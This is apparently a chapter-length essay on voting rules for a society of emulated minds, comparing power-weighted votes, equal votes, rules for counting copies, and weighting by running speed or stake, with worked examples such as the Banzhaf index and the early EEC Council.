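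Neither rule helps if the bargaining range is empty, meaning that no policy is acceptable to both sides. In Salvador Allende's Chile, the government coalition insisted on being able to nationalise several large firms at once, while the opposition would accept only one firm at a time. Reweighting the votes could have changed which side won, but it could not have created a policy that both would accept.

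### What to count as power

To weight votes by power, a city first has to choose a way to measure power. In the earlier example of a city of fast office workers, armed guards and slow retired ems, different measures could favour different groups. If the city allocated votes by the computer hardware each em uses, and the cost of running an em was proportional to its speed, the workers would have 99.98 per cent of the votes. If it allocated them by control of weapons, the guards would have them all. If it allocated them by wealth, the retired might have the most, since they could own the buildings and computers that everyone else rents.

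Hardware is a sensible measure of a faction's power because it limits how many ems the faction can run and how fast they can think. But hardware needs electricity, cooling and physical protection, and whoever controls these can switch it off. It is also unclear whose power a rented computer adds to, since the tenant can run soldiers on it only until the owner shuts it down.

Wealth can buy hardware and weapons, but only while someone is willing to sell them. A rich clan that relies on banks and courts to protect its property may lose that property as soon as a war starts. Herrera and colleagues treat troops and GDP as measures of two different kinds of power, and their theory depends on the difference.

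Control of weapons is the most direct measure of power, though factions can hide weapons, and some of the most important may look like ordinary tools. Control of infrastructure is harder to convert into votes. An electricity company could shut down the city without being able to govern it, and a trade union with little political influence can do great damage by striking. This kind of power is a better argument for a veto over certain decisions than for a larger share of the votes.

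None of these measures shows whether a faction's members would fight, or who would join them. A modestly armed group with loyal allies can be stronger than a better-armed group without them. Any official measure of strength would also reward factions for increasing whatever it counted. If factions got a vote for each weapon, even a peaceful clan would have reason to buy weapons before an election. Some of this incentive exists without weighted votes, because stronger factions can demand more in any negotiation, but a published formula would make the reward automatic.

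A bad theory of war could also produce bad vote weights. Fair Observer's *American Mass Democracy Is Really a Suicide Cult* (2024), an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical vote in which 500 women and one man defeat 499 men. It argues, mainly from men's greater average physical strength, that the 499 men could win a fight and so have reason to reject the result. Wars between large societies also depend on organisation, production, weapons and which soldiers agree to fight, so physical strength would be a very poor guide to vote weights. The piece also concludes, more sensibly, that a majority should be ready to compromise with a minority that might resist, which requires no change in the weights.

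Voters already accept unequal weights in some settings. Plurality's *⿻ Voting*, a chapter on voting methods, lists company elections in which each share carries a vote, federal bodies that weight members by population, and systems that use measures of power such as GDP. It notes that these weights often cause disputes. Someone who buys 51 per cent of a company may be able to loot its assets at the expense of the other 49 per cent. A faction with most of the votes in an em city could loot the public treasury in the same way.

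### Why the right weights can give the wrong influence

Even an accurate measure of strength would not guarantee each faction the right amount of influence, because voting power can differ greatly from vote weight. The Banzhaf index is a common measure of voting power. It is based on every combination of blocs that could vote for a proposal. A bloc is decisive in a combination that wins with it but would lose without it. A bloc's index is its share of all the decisive cases.

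Suppose three clans have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. It passes if the first clan joins with the second, the third, or both. The first clan is decisive in all three combinations. The second is decisive only when it joins with the first alone, because if all three vote in favour, the proposal would still have 51 votes without it. The third is also decisive only when it joins with the first alone. That makes five decisive cases, so the clans have 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the voting power.

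If these weights matched the clans' fighting strength, the second clan would be almost as strong as the first but have only a third of its voting power. It would have no more influence than a clan with a forty-ninth of its strength. The number of votes needed to win also matters:

| Votes needed | Clan with 50 votes | Clan with 49 votes | Clan with 1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
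| 52 to 99 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Raising the threshold from 51 votes to 52 increases the second clan's power from 20 to 50 per cent and leaves the third with none. No threshold in the table gives the clans voting power of 50, 49 and 1 per cent, because three blocs can combine in too few ways to produce such fine differences.

The founders of the EEC wrote a rule with the same defect. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, about 6 per cent of the total. When the Council voted by these weights on a proposal from the European Commission, 12 of the 17 votes were enough to pass it. Luxembourg could make a difference only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number, so it had no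 voting power.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* points out that accounts of this case often leave out a second rule. Decisions that did not require a Commission proposal needed 12 votes and the support of at least four of the six countries. France, Germany and Italy together had enough votes but were one country short, so Luxembourg could be decisive by joining them, though in only one of the 32 ways the other five members could vote.

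Luxembourg also cooperated closely with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had decided their position by majority and then cast their five votes together, each would have been decisive in 18.75 per cent of cases, even under the rule that otherwise gave Luxembourg no power. Belgium and the Netherlands would each have been decisive just as often without the bloc, so by this measure they would have lost nothing by including Luxembourg.

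Clans could gain or lose influence in the same way. A small clan that never affects a result on its own might become important by joining an alliance, without any change in its votes or fighting strength. A city that wanted voting power to follow fighting strength would therefore have to recalculate the weights whenever alliances changed. Even then, the Banzhaf index would be an imperfect guide, because it treats all combinations as equally likely. With the same weights, two clans would get the same scores whether they always agreed or never did.

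A clan whose members all vote together also gains power because independent voters tend to cancel each other out. The statistician Lionel Penrose noticed in the 1940s that, for this reason, a party with twice as many votes usually has more than twice as much power. According to Plurality, 10,000 independent votes have about as much influence as 100 votes cast together. Penrose proposed making a bloc's votes proportional to the square root of its stake. If a city applied this to strength, a clan 100 times as strong as another would get ten times as many votes.

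But a clan with a strength of 100 could then register as four clans with a strength of 25 each. It would have 20 votes instead of 10, and could still cast them together. Plurality acknowledges that the square-root rule is exactly right only if each bloc is perfectly united and independent of all the others. Clans might well be united, but the parts of a clan that had split to gain votes would not be independent of each other.

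### Sure defeats and uncertain wars

The simplest case, with only two blocs, is also the hardest to get right, because under majority rule the bloc with more votes decides every outcome. Suppose the 900 slow ems vote as one bloc and the 100 fast ems as the other. If each fast em had 21 votes, the fast ems would have 70 per cent of the total. They would get 70 per cent of the prize if the city divided it in proportion to votes, but all of it if the majority took everything.

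The slow ems might tolerate this because they could expect even less from a war, but a more evenly matched opponent would not. Suppose one side would win a war with probability 0.6, each side would lose 20 by fighting, and votes follow strength. The stronger side wins every election and takes the whole prize of 100. The weaker side gets nothing from elections but expects 40 − 20 = 20 from a war, so it revolts. With these costs, majority rule weighted by power keeps the peace only if the stronger side would win at least 80 per cent of wars. It works best when one side is so dominant that it has little to fear from a revolt anyway.

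*Vote or fight* treats voting and fighting as two ways to measure the strength of parties competing for political power, and assumes that this power is hard to divide, so one party must win. A faction with 49 per cent of the votes is then certain to lose the election, but a faction with 49 per cent of the fighting strength might still win a war.

A city could imitate the odds of war by drawing one weighted ballot at random and letting that voter's side govern. With 81 votes each, the fast ems would win nine draws out of ten. But when they lost, they would get nothing that term, though they could still expect 70 from a war. They would accept the defeat only if later draws were valuable enough to wait for. *How Democracy Works* describes the same problem in real politics, where a group may take part expecting to gain and then lose more than it is willing to accept. Dividing the budget or the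 seats in government avoids this, at least for things that can be divided.

Power-weighted votes could also make one faction permanently dominant. Przeworski reports that democracies are more likely to fall when one party controls more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and that they are most stable when the head of government changes once every two to five years. If a prize were divided in proportion to votes, the fast ems would need at least 70 per cent of the votes to get their minimum share, which is above two-thirds. The comparison is loose, because Przeworski's democracies gave their citizens equal votes and national income had a much larger effect on their survival than either factor. Still, a rule that keeps the strongest faction content by letting it win every time removes the other side's hope of a turn in office, and that hope is a large part of his explanation of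 why losers obey.

### Whether bargaining power deserves votes

Contractarian philosophers defend a rule by asking whether self-interested people would agree to it. This approach can support giving extra votes to the powerful. Someone who could do well without an agreement will not accept one that treats them the same as someone who has no alternative, and the rules cannot protect anyone unless the powerful accept them.

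Shulman and Bostrom raised this point before their propositions on digital minds, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), when discussing how to compare the preferences of very different minds. They object that giving each mind an equal say could give a thermostat, if it counts as having preferences, the same weight as a complex mind, and that it ignores how strongly a being feels. They add that powerful agents with good alternatives may not accept it as a basis for cooperation. Weights based on bargaining power could solve this last problem, but they think such weights come "perilously close" to "might makes right". Bargaining power also gives no guidance, they point out, to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of what the vulnerable can offer in return.

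How much someone's interests should count is a broader question than how many votes they should have. A person could think that everyone's interests matter equally and still support unequal votes to prevent a war, just as someone can hand a wallet to an armed robber without thinking the robber deserves it. Condorcet similarly explained majority rule as a way to keep the peace.

The bargain has the same flaw as a robber's offer. The slow ems are better off with 30 than with the −10 they could expect from a war, but the fast ems are the ones threatening to start it. If the fast ems agreed never to use force, they would have no claim to more than an equal share per person. The slow ems' consent shows that they prefer 30 to a war, which is little evidence that the division is fair. Writing the weights into a constitution may be worse than paying a robber once, because it turns the threat into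 a legal right that will be inherited by people who never made or faced the threat.

Defenders can answer that every workable constitution makes some concession to people who could destroy it, and that refusing on principle may get the weak killed. This is a good reason to give the fast ems 70, but not 90 or 100, because peace is no safer when the slow ems accept less. Contractarians who think the terms should reflect bargaining power would usually give the fast side more than its minimum. Splitting the 30 in the bargaining range equally, for example, would give the fast side 85. Someone who cares only about peace has no preference between 70 and 85, but someone who also cares about equality would choose 70.

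Shulman and Bostrom suggest that even a very unequal division of resources between humans and digital minds can leave both well off if there is enough to share. They imagine giving 0.01 per cent to humans and 99.99 per cent to digital minds that benefit from resources far more efficiently than humans do. If digital minds made the world vastly richer, humans might find this almost as good as having everything. They think it would be harder to ensure that neither side later takes the other's share, and a small share of the votes would give humans little protection against that.

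Contractarian reasoning can favour humans as well as ems. Shulman and Bostrom note that some contractarian theories would entitle humans to a correspondingly large share of resources if they had far more power than digital minds. They urge anyone tempted by this to remember that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Humans who relied on such an argument would also have little ground to complain if digital minds later became the more powerful group.

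Bargaining power is an especially poor basis for the rights of those who cannot bargain. An em whose file is in storage cannot fight, strike or refuse to sign an agreement, so a rule based only on power would give it no votes and no say over whether anyone ever ran it again.

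## The case for equal votes, and how to count people who copy themselves

Philosophers who defend equal votes think citizens owe one another equal standing, regardless of what each could win by force, so nobody should have to bargain for a place in politics. Copying makes this harder to put into practice, because a government has to decide how many citizens there are before it can treat them equally.

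### Why each person should have one vote

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero summarises the usual argument for equal votes, before criticising it, in *Power Inversion Democracy*. People are entitled to equal respect, and to live as they like so far as other people's freedom allows. They need to work together, but they disagree about what to do, and if they waited until everyone agreed, they might never act. Equal votes let them act, and give each person as much power as they can have if everyone has the same amount.

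Thomas Christiano adds that people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals. He bases both the authority of a democracy and the limits of that authority on this principle of public equality (Mladenović 2015, *Public Equality, Democracy and Justice*). *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) summarises the argument: justice requires advancing everyone's interests equally, but citizens have to shape a common world despite their disagreements and limited understanding. A ruler who sincerely tried to weigh everyone's interests equally could easily get them wrong, and the people who lost out would have no way to check, whereas anyone can check whether they have as many votes as their neighbour. David Estlund, who defends democracy partly because he thinks it tends to reach good decisions, grants that an argument like Christiano's has the advantage of not needing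 that claim.

In two 2014 articles called *Rule Over None*, Niko Kolodny focuses on how people stand in relation to one another. He argues that if one person can decide what happens to another, who has no equal chance to influence the decision, the second person is the first one's inferior, even if the first is kind and decides well. If fast ems had 81 votes each, the slow ems would be their subordinates even if the fast ems always treated them generously.

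Some egalitarians are less sure about equal votes. Li (2022) points out that the political philosopher John Rawls discussed them only briefly and allowed that limits on one person, one vote could be consistent with justice. Jason Brennan, quoted by Econlib, thinks people value equal votes mainly as a symbol of full membership in the nation. He objects that "democracy is not a poem or a painting" but a way of deciding how a government uses force. This is a fair reply to anyone who values the vote only as a symbol, but a weaker one to Kolodny's argument, because a government's use of force is a good reason to care who controls it. Robert Sugden, also quoted by Econlib, adds that people with equal votes can still defer to those they think more competent, but the supposedly competent can't insist on it.

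Two further arguments for equal votes don't depend on equal standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes the Rae-Taylor theorem, which shows that majority rule gives each voter the best prospects of getting their way if everyone is equally likely to favour either of two options. With three such voters, each gets their way three times out of four. If one of them decided alone, the other two would get their way only half the time. The other argument is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 10,001 voters judge independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

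Copying undermines both arguments. If two of the three voters are fresh copies of the same em, they agree on everything and win every vote, and the third voter gets their way only half the time. If all 10,001 voters are fresh copies of one em, the majority is right 51 per cent of the time, just as that em would be alone. New copies add votes but no information. Kolodny's argument still applies to them in full, since a copy has to live under the law like anyone else. So whether a copy should have a vote depends partly on whether the vote is meant to protect the voter or to improve the decision.

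### Numbers as a peaceful settlement

The political theorist Jon Elster offers a more practical explanation for the success of equal votes. In a 1994 passage that Econlib quotes, he lists groups that have claimed to be superior, including the rich, the old, the educated, the nobility, the followers of a particular religion, and men. When many such groups compete, he argues, "only quantity can emerge as a peaceful focal-point solution". A focal point is an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too.

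Elster's hypothesis is that equal votes arose as a compromise. If the rich want votes in proportion to wealth, the old in proportion to age, and the educated in proportion to years of schooling, each group would lose under the others' rules. A headcount may be nobody's first choice, but it is an obvious compromise, and nobody has to admit to being inferior to accept it. If Elster is right, the compromise was slow to arrive, since people in almost every country disputed political equality until recently.

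A headcount can settle a dispute of this kind only if people agree on what to count and no group can quickly change the number. With ems, neither condition would hold. Suppose there are 8 billion ordinary humans and 2 trillion ems, all copied from 300 originals. If every copy has a vote, the humans have 0.4 per cent of the total. If the copies of each original share one vote, the ems together have about one vote in every 27 million. Each side could appeal to equality to defend the count that favoured it. The old dispute about whose qualities matter would become a dispute about what makes someone a separate person.

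People might still find another number to agree on. A contributor to *Ideas wanted* suggested that everyone who has a vote today should keep it, and that anyone who makes a copy should split their vote with the copy. Before copying begins, the electoral roll is a plausible focal point because it already exists and nobody compiled it with copying in mind. But once some clans have made a trillion copies and others ten, freezing the roll would reward whoever had copied most, and starting again from the originals would take votes from nearly everyone who had them. A society that wanted to rely on such a number would be wise to choose its rule early.

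### Giving more votes to the weak

Guerrero accepts the ideal of equal political power but denies that equal votes achieve it. Some people can pay for campaigns, some have a following, and some influence what others believe. He calls these economic, social and epistemic power. A billionaire who owns newspapers has more power than a cook in a diner, even though each has one vote. He therefore proposes giving everyone a power score and weighting their vote in inverse proportion to it, which is the opposite of power-weighted voting.

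In his example, officials rank 100 million voters by power and divide them into 100 groups of a million. Members of the most powerful group get one vote each, members of the next get two, and so on up to 100 for members of the least powerful group. The weakest million would have about as many votes as the most powerful 14 million combined, and the weaker half of voters would have about 75 per cent of all votes.

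He argues that politicians would have to seek support from people who need public services instead of people who can buy their own. He also argues that someone who did not know what their position in society would be would probably prefer the scheme, since the powerful can manage without much help from the state. Critics might say that unequal votes insult those who get fewer. He replies that giving someone more votes does not imply that they deserve more power, and that anyone whose score fell would gain votes. Critics might also worry that the least powerful are less educated. He answers that they may be well placed to notice whether their own housing or healthcare is improving, and that well-informed voters are often more partisan and closed-minded.

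One difficulty is that dividing people into 100 groups by rank would give some of them 100 times as many votes as others, even if everyone's power were nearly equal. Guerrero recognises that the scores must reflect how much inequality there is.

Among ems, the scheme could also provoke the revolt that power-weighted votes are meant to prevent. In the city of 900 slow ems and 100 fast ems, giving each slow em 81 votes and each fast em one would leave the fast ems with 0.14 per cent of the votes. If the city divided its prize of 100 in proportion to votes, the fast ems would get 0.14, although they could expect 70 from a war. However, the power that Guerrero wants to offset is political influence, which can be very different from fighting strength. A poorly paid guard with no followers, for example, would get extra votes despite being armed.

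His argument also exposes a weakness in the case for power-weighted votes. Factions that are strong in a fight are often influential in politics already, so matching votes to strength without allowing for lobbying would count the same power twice. Suppose lobbying lets the fast ems turn 10 per cent of the votes into 50 per cent of the prize. They would then need only a little more to reach the 70 per cent that keeps the peace, and giving them 70 per cent of the votes could take them far beyond it.

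Copying would make power inversion easy to abuse. A new copy owns nothing and has no followers, so it would get the strongest possible vote, about twice the average in Guerrero's example. A rich clan could make thousands of copies and have them vote for its interests. To prevent this, officials would have to score each clan as a whole, which means deciding whether its members are one political unit or many.

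### Four ways to count copies

Suppose 1,000 ems vote on a proposal, with 501 in favour and 499 against. Before the count, one opponent makes three copies of herself, and all three agree with her. The result depends on the rule for counting them:

| Rule | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 501 | 502 | Fails |
| One vote per original, shared among its copies | 501 | 499 | Passes |
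| Votes after a delay, if the new copies are still waiting | 501 | 499 | Passes |
| Votes after a delay, once they have waited long enough | 501 | 502 | Fails |
| Licensed copying, if she had no licences | 501 | 499 | Passes |
| Licensed copying, if she had three licences | 501 | 502 | Fails |

**One vote per copy** is the simplest rule, and it gives everyone who has to obey the law the same vote. But one supporter of the proposal could make two copies and win by 503 to 502, and an opponent could reply with two more. The rule counts every ballot equally but lets people who can copy themselves create more ballots. If only one of the original 1,000 voters could afford to run 1,000 copies, she would decide every question, and the other 999 would be her subordinates in just the way Kolodny objects to. An egalitarian who cares about people's power over one another therefore has a reason to reject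 this rule, even though it is the most literal form of equality. A separate problem is whether an election result means anything if people made copies just to sway it.

**One vote per original.** Under the version in *Ideas wanted*, the total number of votes never changes. If copies start with their source's opinions, copying doesn't affect the result, which can change only if someone changes their mind. In the example, if the four opponents each had a quarter of a vote and one switched sides, the proposal would pass by 501.25 to 498.75.

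This rule is weak because copies can go on to live separate lives. After 50 years with different jobs, friends and politics, each of the four would still have only a quarter of a vote. The shares would also be unequal if an em had to give half her remaining vote to each new copy. Making three copies one after another would leave the first with a half, the second with a quarter, and the third and the em herself with an eighth each. The contributor who proposed the rule would have applied it to children too, which is consistent but would give an only child more voting power than a child with nine siblings.

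The death of a copy causes another problem. Hanson's plumber splits into a thousand copies each morning and ends all but one after work. If a copy's share disappears when it ends, the survivor is left with a thousandth of a vote. If the share returns to the surviving copies, he gets his whole vote back. But every copy then gains a little influence when another ends, so a clan divided over politics would have a reason to delete its dissenters.

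Another contributor to *Ideas wanted* proposed giving copies the vote only after they have had time to diverge from their source. This would stop people from gaining votes by copying themselves just before an election and merging again just after it. But a clan could still make copies early enough for them to vote, and it would have a reason to make copies whose opinions change as little as possible.

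The length of the delay also depends on whether the law counts subjective or calendar years. Suppose copies had to wait 18 years, like human children. If the law counted subjective years, a copy running at a thousand times human speed could qualify in under a week, while one running at a thousandth of human speed would need 18,000 calendar years. If the law counted calendar years, a clan could run its copies at a thousandth of human speed while they waited. Each would experience less than a week and keep much the same opinions. If the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, the whole wait would cost no more than running a copy at human speed for less than a week. Requiring 18 years of each kind would prevent both tricks, but it would exclude the slowest ems from politics more or less permanently.

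Testing whether a copy had diverged from its source would avoid the problem of time. Contributors thought that copies could cheat on such a test, and that a government which required them to differ politically from their source might as well set policy itself. Another suggestion was to wait until a copy had absorbed the values of the rest of the population before letting it vote. But a hostile copy could pretend to have done so, and elections would serve little purpose if a society admitted only voters who agreed with it.

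**Licensed copying.** A state could allow only a fixed number of new copies and give each licensed copy a full vote. Its members would then be equal citizens, and nobody could enlarge the electorate at will. But even if the state could enforce the limit, whoever issued the licences could favour their own side. If the 501 supporters of the proposal form the government, they can license copies of themselves and refuse their opponents until their majority is secure.

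Giving every voter one licence would remove this discretion. If everyone used theirs, the proposal would pass by 1,002 to 998, in the same proportion as before. But if all the opponents could afford a copy and only 200 supporters could, it would fail by 701 to 998. The state could prevent this by paying to run every licensed copy, which would be expensive, or by forbidding copies, which many ems would want.

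A contributor to *Ideas wanted* proposed that the penalty for copying without a licence should be that the copy takes over all the legal rights of the person who made it, including property and the vote. The opponent in the example would lose her vote to her copies, and the result would not change. Another contributor replied that an em has no reason, before copying, to care more about one future self than the other, so the penalty might not deter anyone. The penalty would also leave each of a hundred illegal copies with a hundredth of the property, which might be too little to live on.

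The same discussion included a proposal that avoids counting minds. Instead of electing a leader, minds would each contribute some of their memories to a composite leader, and duplicate memories would go in only once. A person who had lived in poverty or lost a child could make sure the leader knew what it was like. Fresh copies would add nothing, because they have nothing new to remember. But someone would have to choose which memories were duplicates and how to combine them, and that person could have more influence than any voter. Two people can also remember the same strike and draw opposite conclusions from it. The proposal also needs a technology for combining minds that Hanson assumes ems will not have.

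### A mind that divides and merges

If minds could merge as well as divide, there might be no stable number of voters to count. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines an AI with a humanlike mind that is a single individual on Monday. On Tuesday it divides into a thousand copies, which do different tasks. On Wednesday they recombine into one individual who remembers everything the thousand did. On Thursday it divides into a thousand again, but 200 of the copies lead separate lives and never merge back.

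If each of the thousand copies gets a full vote, a mind can divide before an election and choose the winner, which is unfair to everyone else. If all the copies share one vote, the rule is unfair to the 200 who left, because they have a thousandth of a vote each, or a fifth of a vote between them. They could recover their influence only by merging with the others, which Schwitzgebel suggests might resemble a death sentence for someone who wanted to go on living as a separate individual.

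A law could have all copies of a mind start by sharing one vote, and let each copy earn a full vote by living separately for, say, ten years. Copies that existed for only a day would never earn one. This seems fairer than giving every copy a full vote immediately or making them share one forever, but a mind could still make 200 loyal copies and wait ten years.

Schwitzgebel also considers a compromise for AI systems that may or may not be persons, in which each system's vote is weighted by the probability that it is one. A system thought 15 per cent likely to be a person would get 15 per cent of a vote. He finds this unsatisfactory, because it makes the system a second-class citizen if it is a person and may still distort elections if it is not. If new copies' votes were discounted in the same way, a losing side could still win by making more copies. In the vote of 501 to 499, it would need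 14 copies instead of three, which would give it 501.1 votes.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from Rawls's account of a person as someone with two capacities. One is for a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. The other is for a conception of the good, the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. They argue that an AI could have both capacities without being able to feel anything. They do not think any current system has them, but in their view one that did would be a free and equal citizen, entitled to take part in politics.

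Even so, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject extending human citizens' rights to such a system unchanged. One person, one vote presupposes that persons are separate, easy to count and likely to remain the same individuals over time. A system that can copy itself and merge with its copies, or with other systems, may contain no definite number of persons. They ask how many votes it should have and leave the question open.

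Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account may help decide how to count short-lived copies. They hold that a person exercises the two capacities over a complete life, so they doubt that an instance of a language model that lasts a few minutes could be a person, even if it could feel. By the same reasoning, a government might treat an em that runs for an hour as an episode in its source's life and give it a share in its source's vote. The em could object that it remembers decades of that life and has as good a claim to be continuing it as any other copy. The account also counts against testing how far copies have diverged. On Rawls's view, anyone who has the two capacities to a sufficient degree is an equal, however much people differ above that level, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it would be insulting to examine prospective citizens' minds before admitting them.

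They also wonder whether humans and artificial persons should share a constitution at all, or live as two peoples under something like international law. Separation would keep humans from being outnumbered at home, but the artificial persons would still have to decide how to count one another, and the two peoples would have to decide how much weight each had in common decisions. Federal systems face a mild version of this problem. Guerrero notes that Vermont, with 650,000 people, and California, with more than 40 million, elect two senators each, so a Vermonter's vote for the Senate has about 62 times the weight of a Californian's. To the extent that Americans accept this, it is because they regard the states as communities with their own claim to representation. Clans might make the same claim, but giving each clan an equal vote would make their members' votes very unequal.

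### Equal status and limits on votes

Schwitzgebel rejects two common reasons for the simpler solution of denying that copies are persons. One is that a mind matters less if it can be duplicated, which he thinks overrates being irreplaceable. The other is that created minds have weaker claims because they owe their existence to their creators. He thinks creators are instead responsible for the minds they make, as parents are for their children. If he is right, an em who makes a copy gains duties to it but no right to direct its vote.

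Bostrom and Shulman's principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, which holds that a being's origin makes no difference to its moral status, leads to a similar conclusion. They pair it with substrate non-discrimination, which holds that it also makes no difference whether the same mind runs on a computer or a brain. Both principles are mainly meant to prevent digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste. They allow for possible exceptions. On some theories, for example, a being's status depends partly on its relationships, so a human baby or a pet may have a higher status than its mental abilities alone would give it.

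Moral status is about whether someone's interests matter for their own sake. It does not settle what rights they should have in every situation. A doctor with one dose of a life-saving drug may give it to a younger patient, who has more years to gain, without thinking that the older patient matters less. A parent may help their own child before a stranger's. Similarly, Bostrom and Shulman think there can be overriding practical reasons for the law to treat two beings of equal status differently. They use this reasoning to defend limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. Such limits would reduce both the harm done by illegal copying and the incentive for it.

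One objection is that the copies did nothing wrong. In the vote of 501 to 499, the opponent broke the law, and her three copies lost their right to vote because of it. One reply is that each copy remembers deciding to break the law. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances may share some rights and responsibilities, just as the law holds a person responsible for what they did years ago. This reply works for copies of a willing lawbreaker, but not for copies of an em whose file someone stole, who are no more responsible for the crime than any other kidnapping victim.

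The limit is easier to defend if it goes no further than its purpose requires. Illegal copies could share their source's vote but keep their property, legal protection and right to speak. Sharing the vote would be enough to keep the result at 501 to 499. Christiano's demand for visible equality would also favour a limit that applied to every clan and expired after a fixed period, since copies could then see that the law was aimed at how they were made and not at their worth. But a government would decide which copies were illegal, and it would have an obvious motive to rule mostly against those who supported the opposition.

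## The case for weighting votes by running speed, stake or competence

A four-year term lasts 4,000 subjective years for a kilo-em and about a day and a half for a milli-em. Both have the same say under equal voting, however carefully a government counts copies. Some writers would weight votes by how fast the voter runs, how much the voter has at stake, or how likely the voter is to choose well. Unlike the case for weighting votes by fighting strength, their arguments do not depend on what anyone could take by force.

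### Votes in proportion to running speed

The cost of running an em goes a long way to explain why Hanson thinks speed-weighted voting more workable than one em, one vote. Suppose a clan can afford the hardware for one kilo-em. If cost is proportional to speed, the clan could use the same hardware in other ways:

| Ems on the same hardware | Votes if each em has one | Votes in proportion to speed |
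|---|---|---|
| 1 kilo-em | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 ems at human speed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 milli-ems | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Under speed weighting, two copies at half speed have the same total weight as one at full speed, so a clan gains no voting power by splitting. A registrar also doesn't have to decide whether two copies are one citizen or two.

The registrar has to know how fast every em runs. Hanson expects that ems could vary their speed for short periods, so a rule that used each em's speed at the moment of the poll would encourage ems to rent extra hardware for an hour. An em that normally ran at human speed could multiply its votes by a thousand. If the rule used its average speed over the previous year, the same hour would raise its votes by only 11 per cent. But the registrar would then need a year's record of all the computing each em had used, on every machine, which is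 the kind of intrusive monitoring Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed requires.

An average also leaves open how to count copies that ended during the year. Hanson's plumber runs a thousand copies for two hours every morning. If the survivor inherited the weight of the others, he would have about 84 times as many votes as a neighbour who ran at human speed all day. If their weight lapsed, he would have about as many votes as the neighbour, despite paying for far more computing.

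Cost is also not exactly proportional to speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving an em's speed halves the computing it needs, but leaves its memory needs about the same. Suppose that at human speed the computing costs 1 and the memory 0.01. A milli-em then costs 0.011 and has a thousandth of a vote, so a clan pays about 11 times as much per vote for milli-ems as for ems at human speed. At high speeds, Shulman and Bostrom expect each further increase to cost more as hardware approaches the limits of technology. A faction that wanted to buy votes would therefore get the most for its money at intermediate speeds.

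The moral argument for weighting votes by speed is that faster ems live through more subjective time under the same laws. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. By the same reasoning, a law that wastes an hour of every subjective day takes a thousand times as many hours per calendar year from a kilo-em as from a human. Hanson expects that within a few subjective centuries ems will become too inflexible to compete, so a kilo-em could go through its whole career between two elections.

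More frequent elections would help fast ems without giving them extra votes, but would burden slow ones. If a city voted every 35 hours, a kilo-em would vote about once every four subjective years. A milli-em would face an election every two subjective minutes, and if voting took one of those minutes, it would spend about half its life voting.

Philosophers have debated a similar proposal for humans, that old people's votes should count for less because they will live with a decision for less time. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, introduces a paper on this question by Axel Gosseries, who finds the main arguments plausible at first sight but thinks they face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections. One difficulty, which also applies to ems, is that the time someone will spend under a government is a poor measure of what that government could do to them.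 A milli-em experiences only a day and a half of each term, but a government could deprive it of centuries by switching off the computer it runs on.

### Why speed-weighted votes follow money

If cost is proportional to speed, weighting votes by speed gives one vote for each unit of computing. Anyone who can buy more computing can have more votes, whether they use it to run faster or to run more copies. Gizmodo reports Hanson's estimate that ems at a million times human speed might cost a billion times as much as ems at a thousandth of human speed, and the faster ems would also have a billion times as many votes.

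Some online organisations already weight votes by stake. Strnad (2025) describes decentralised autonomous organisations, which run largely on computer code and have no central management. They typically give one vote per token, and in most cases the voting rights are publicly traded. Someone who divides 100 tokens among 100 accounts still has 100 votes, so nobody can gain influence by pretending to be many people. But someone with 100 tokens who buys another 100 doubles their votes.

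Speed-weighted votes would depend more on spending than on wealth. A rich em who retired and lived slowly would have very few votes, even if it owned the building that housed everyone else's computers. A poor kilo-em would have a thousand votes if its employer paid for the hardware. This might protect against rule by the rich, but it would give employers a good deal of control. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run faster than other workers, so they would have more votes. A firm could also slow down employees who opposed its favourite candidate and speed up supporters.

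Weighting votes in proportion to speed would also make political inequality easy to see. Hanson thinks speeds would cluster at levels about eight times apart and that faster ems would have higher status. An em would then have about eight times as many votes as one a level below it, and about 512 times as many as one three levels below. Egalitarians such as Kolodny, who object to some citizens being subordinate to others, would have stronger grounds for objecting here than in most human societies.

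Weighting votes by running speed would leave humans who stayed in their own bodies with almost no influence. In the earlier example of 8 billion humans and 2 trillion ems, the humans' share of the votes would fall from 0.4 per cent to 0.0004 per cent if every em ran at a thousand times human speed.

### Votes in proportion to stake

Supporters of speed weighting treat subjective time as a measure of how much a government matters to someone. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defend the more general principle that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Under this principle, equal votes are appropriate when everyone has about the same amount to gain or lose.

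Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, make a related criticism that one person, one vote gives everyone an equal chance to influence the result but does not give stronger interests proportionally more weight. Suppose 501 ems would each gain 1 from closing a data centre and 499 would each lose 100. The majority votes to close it, for a total gain of 501 and a total loss of 49,900. If votes were proportional to stakes, the 499 would win easily. In general, the side with more at stake in total would win, so long as everyone voted for their own interests.

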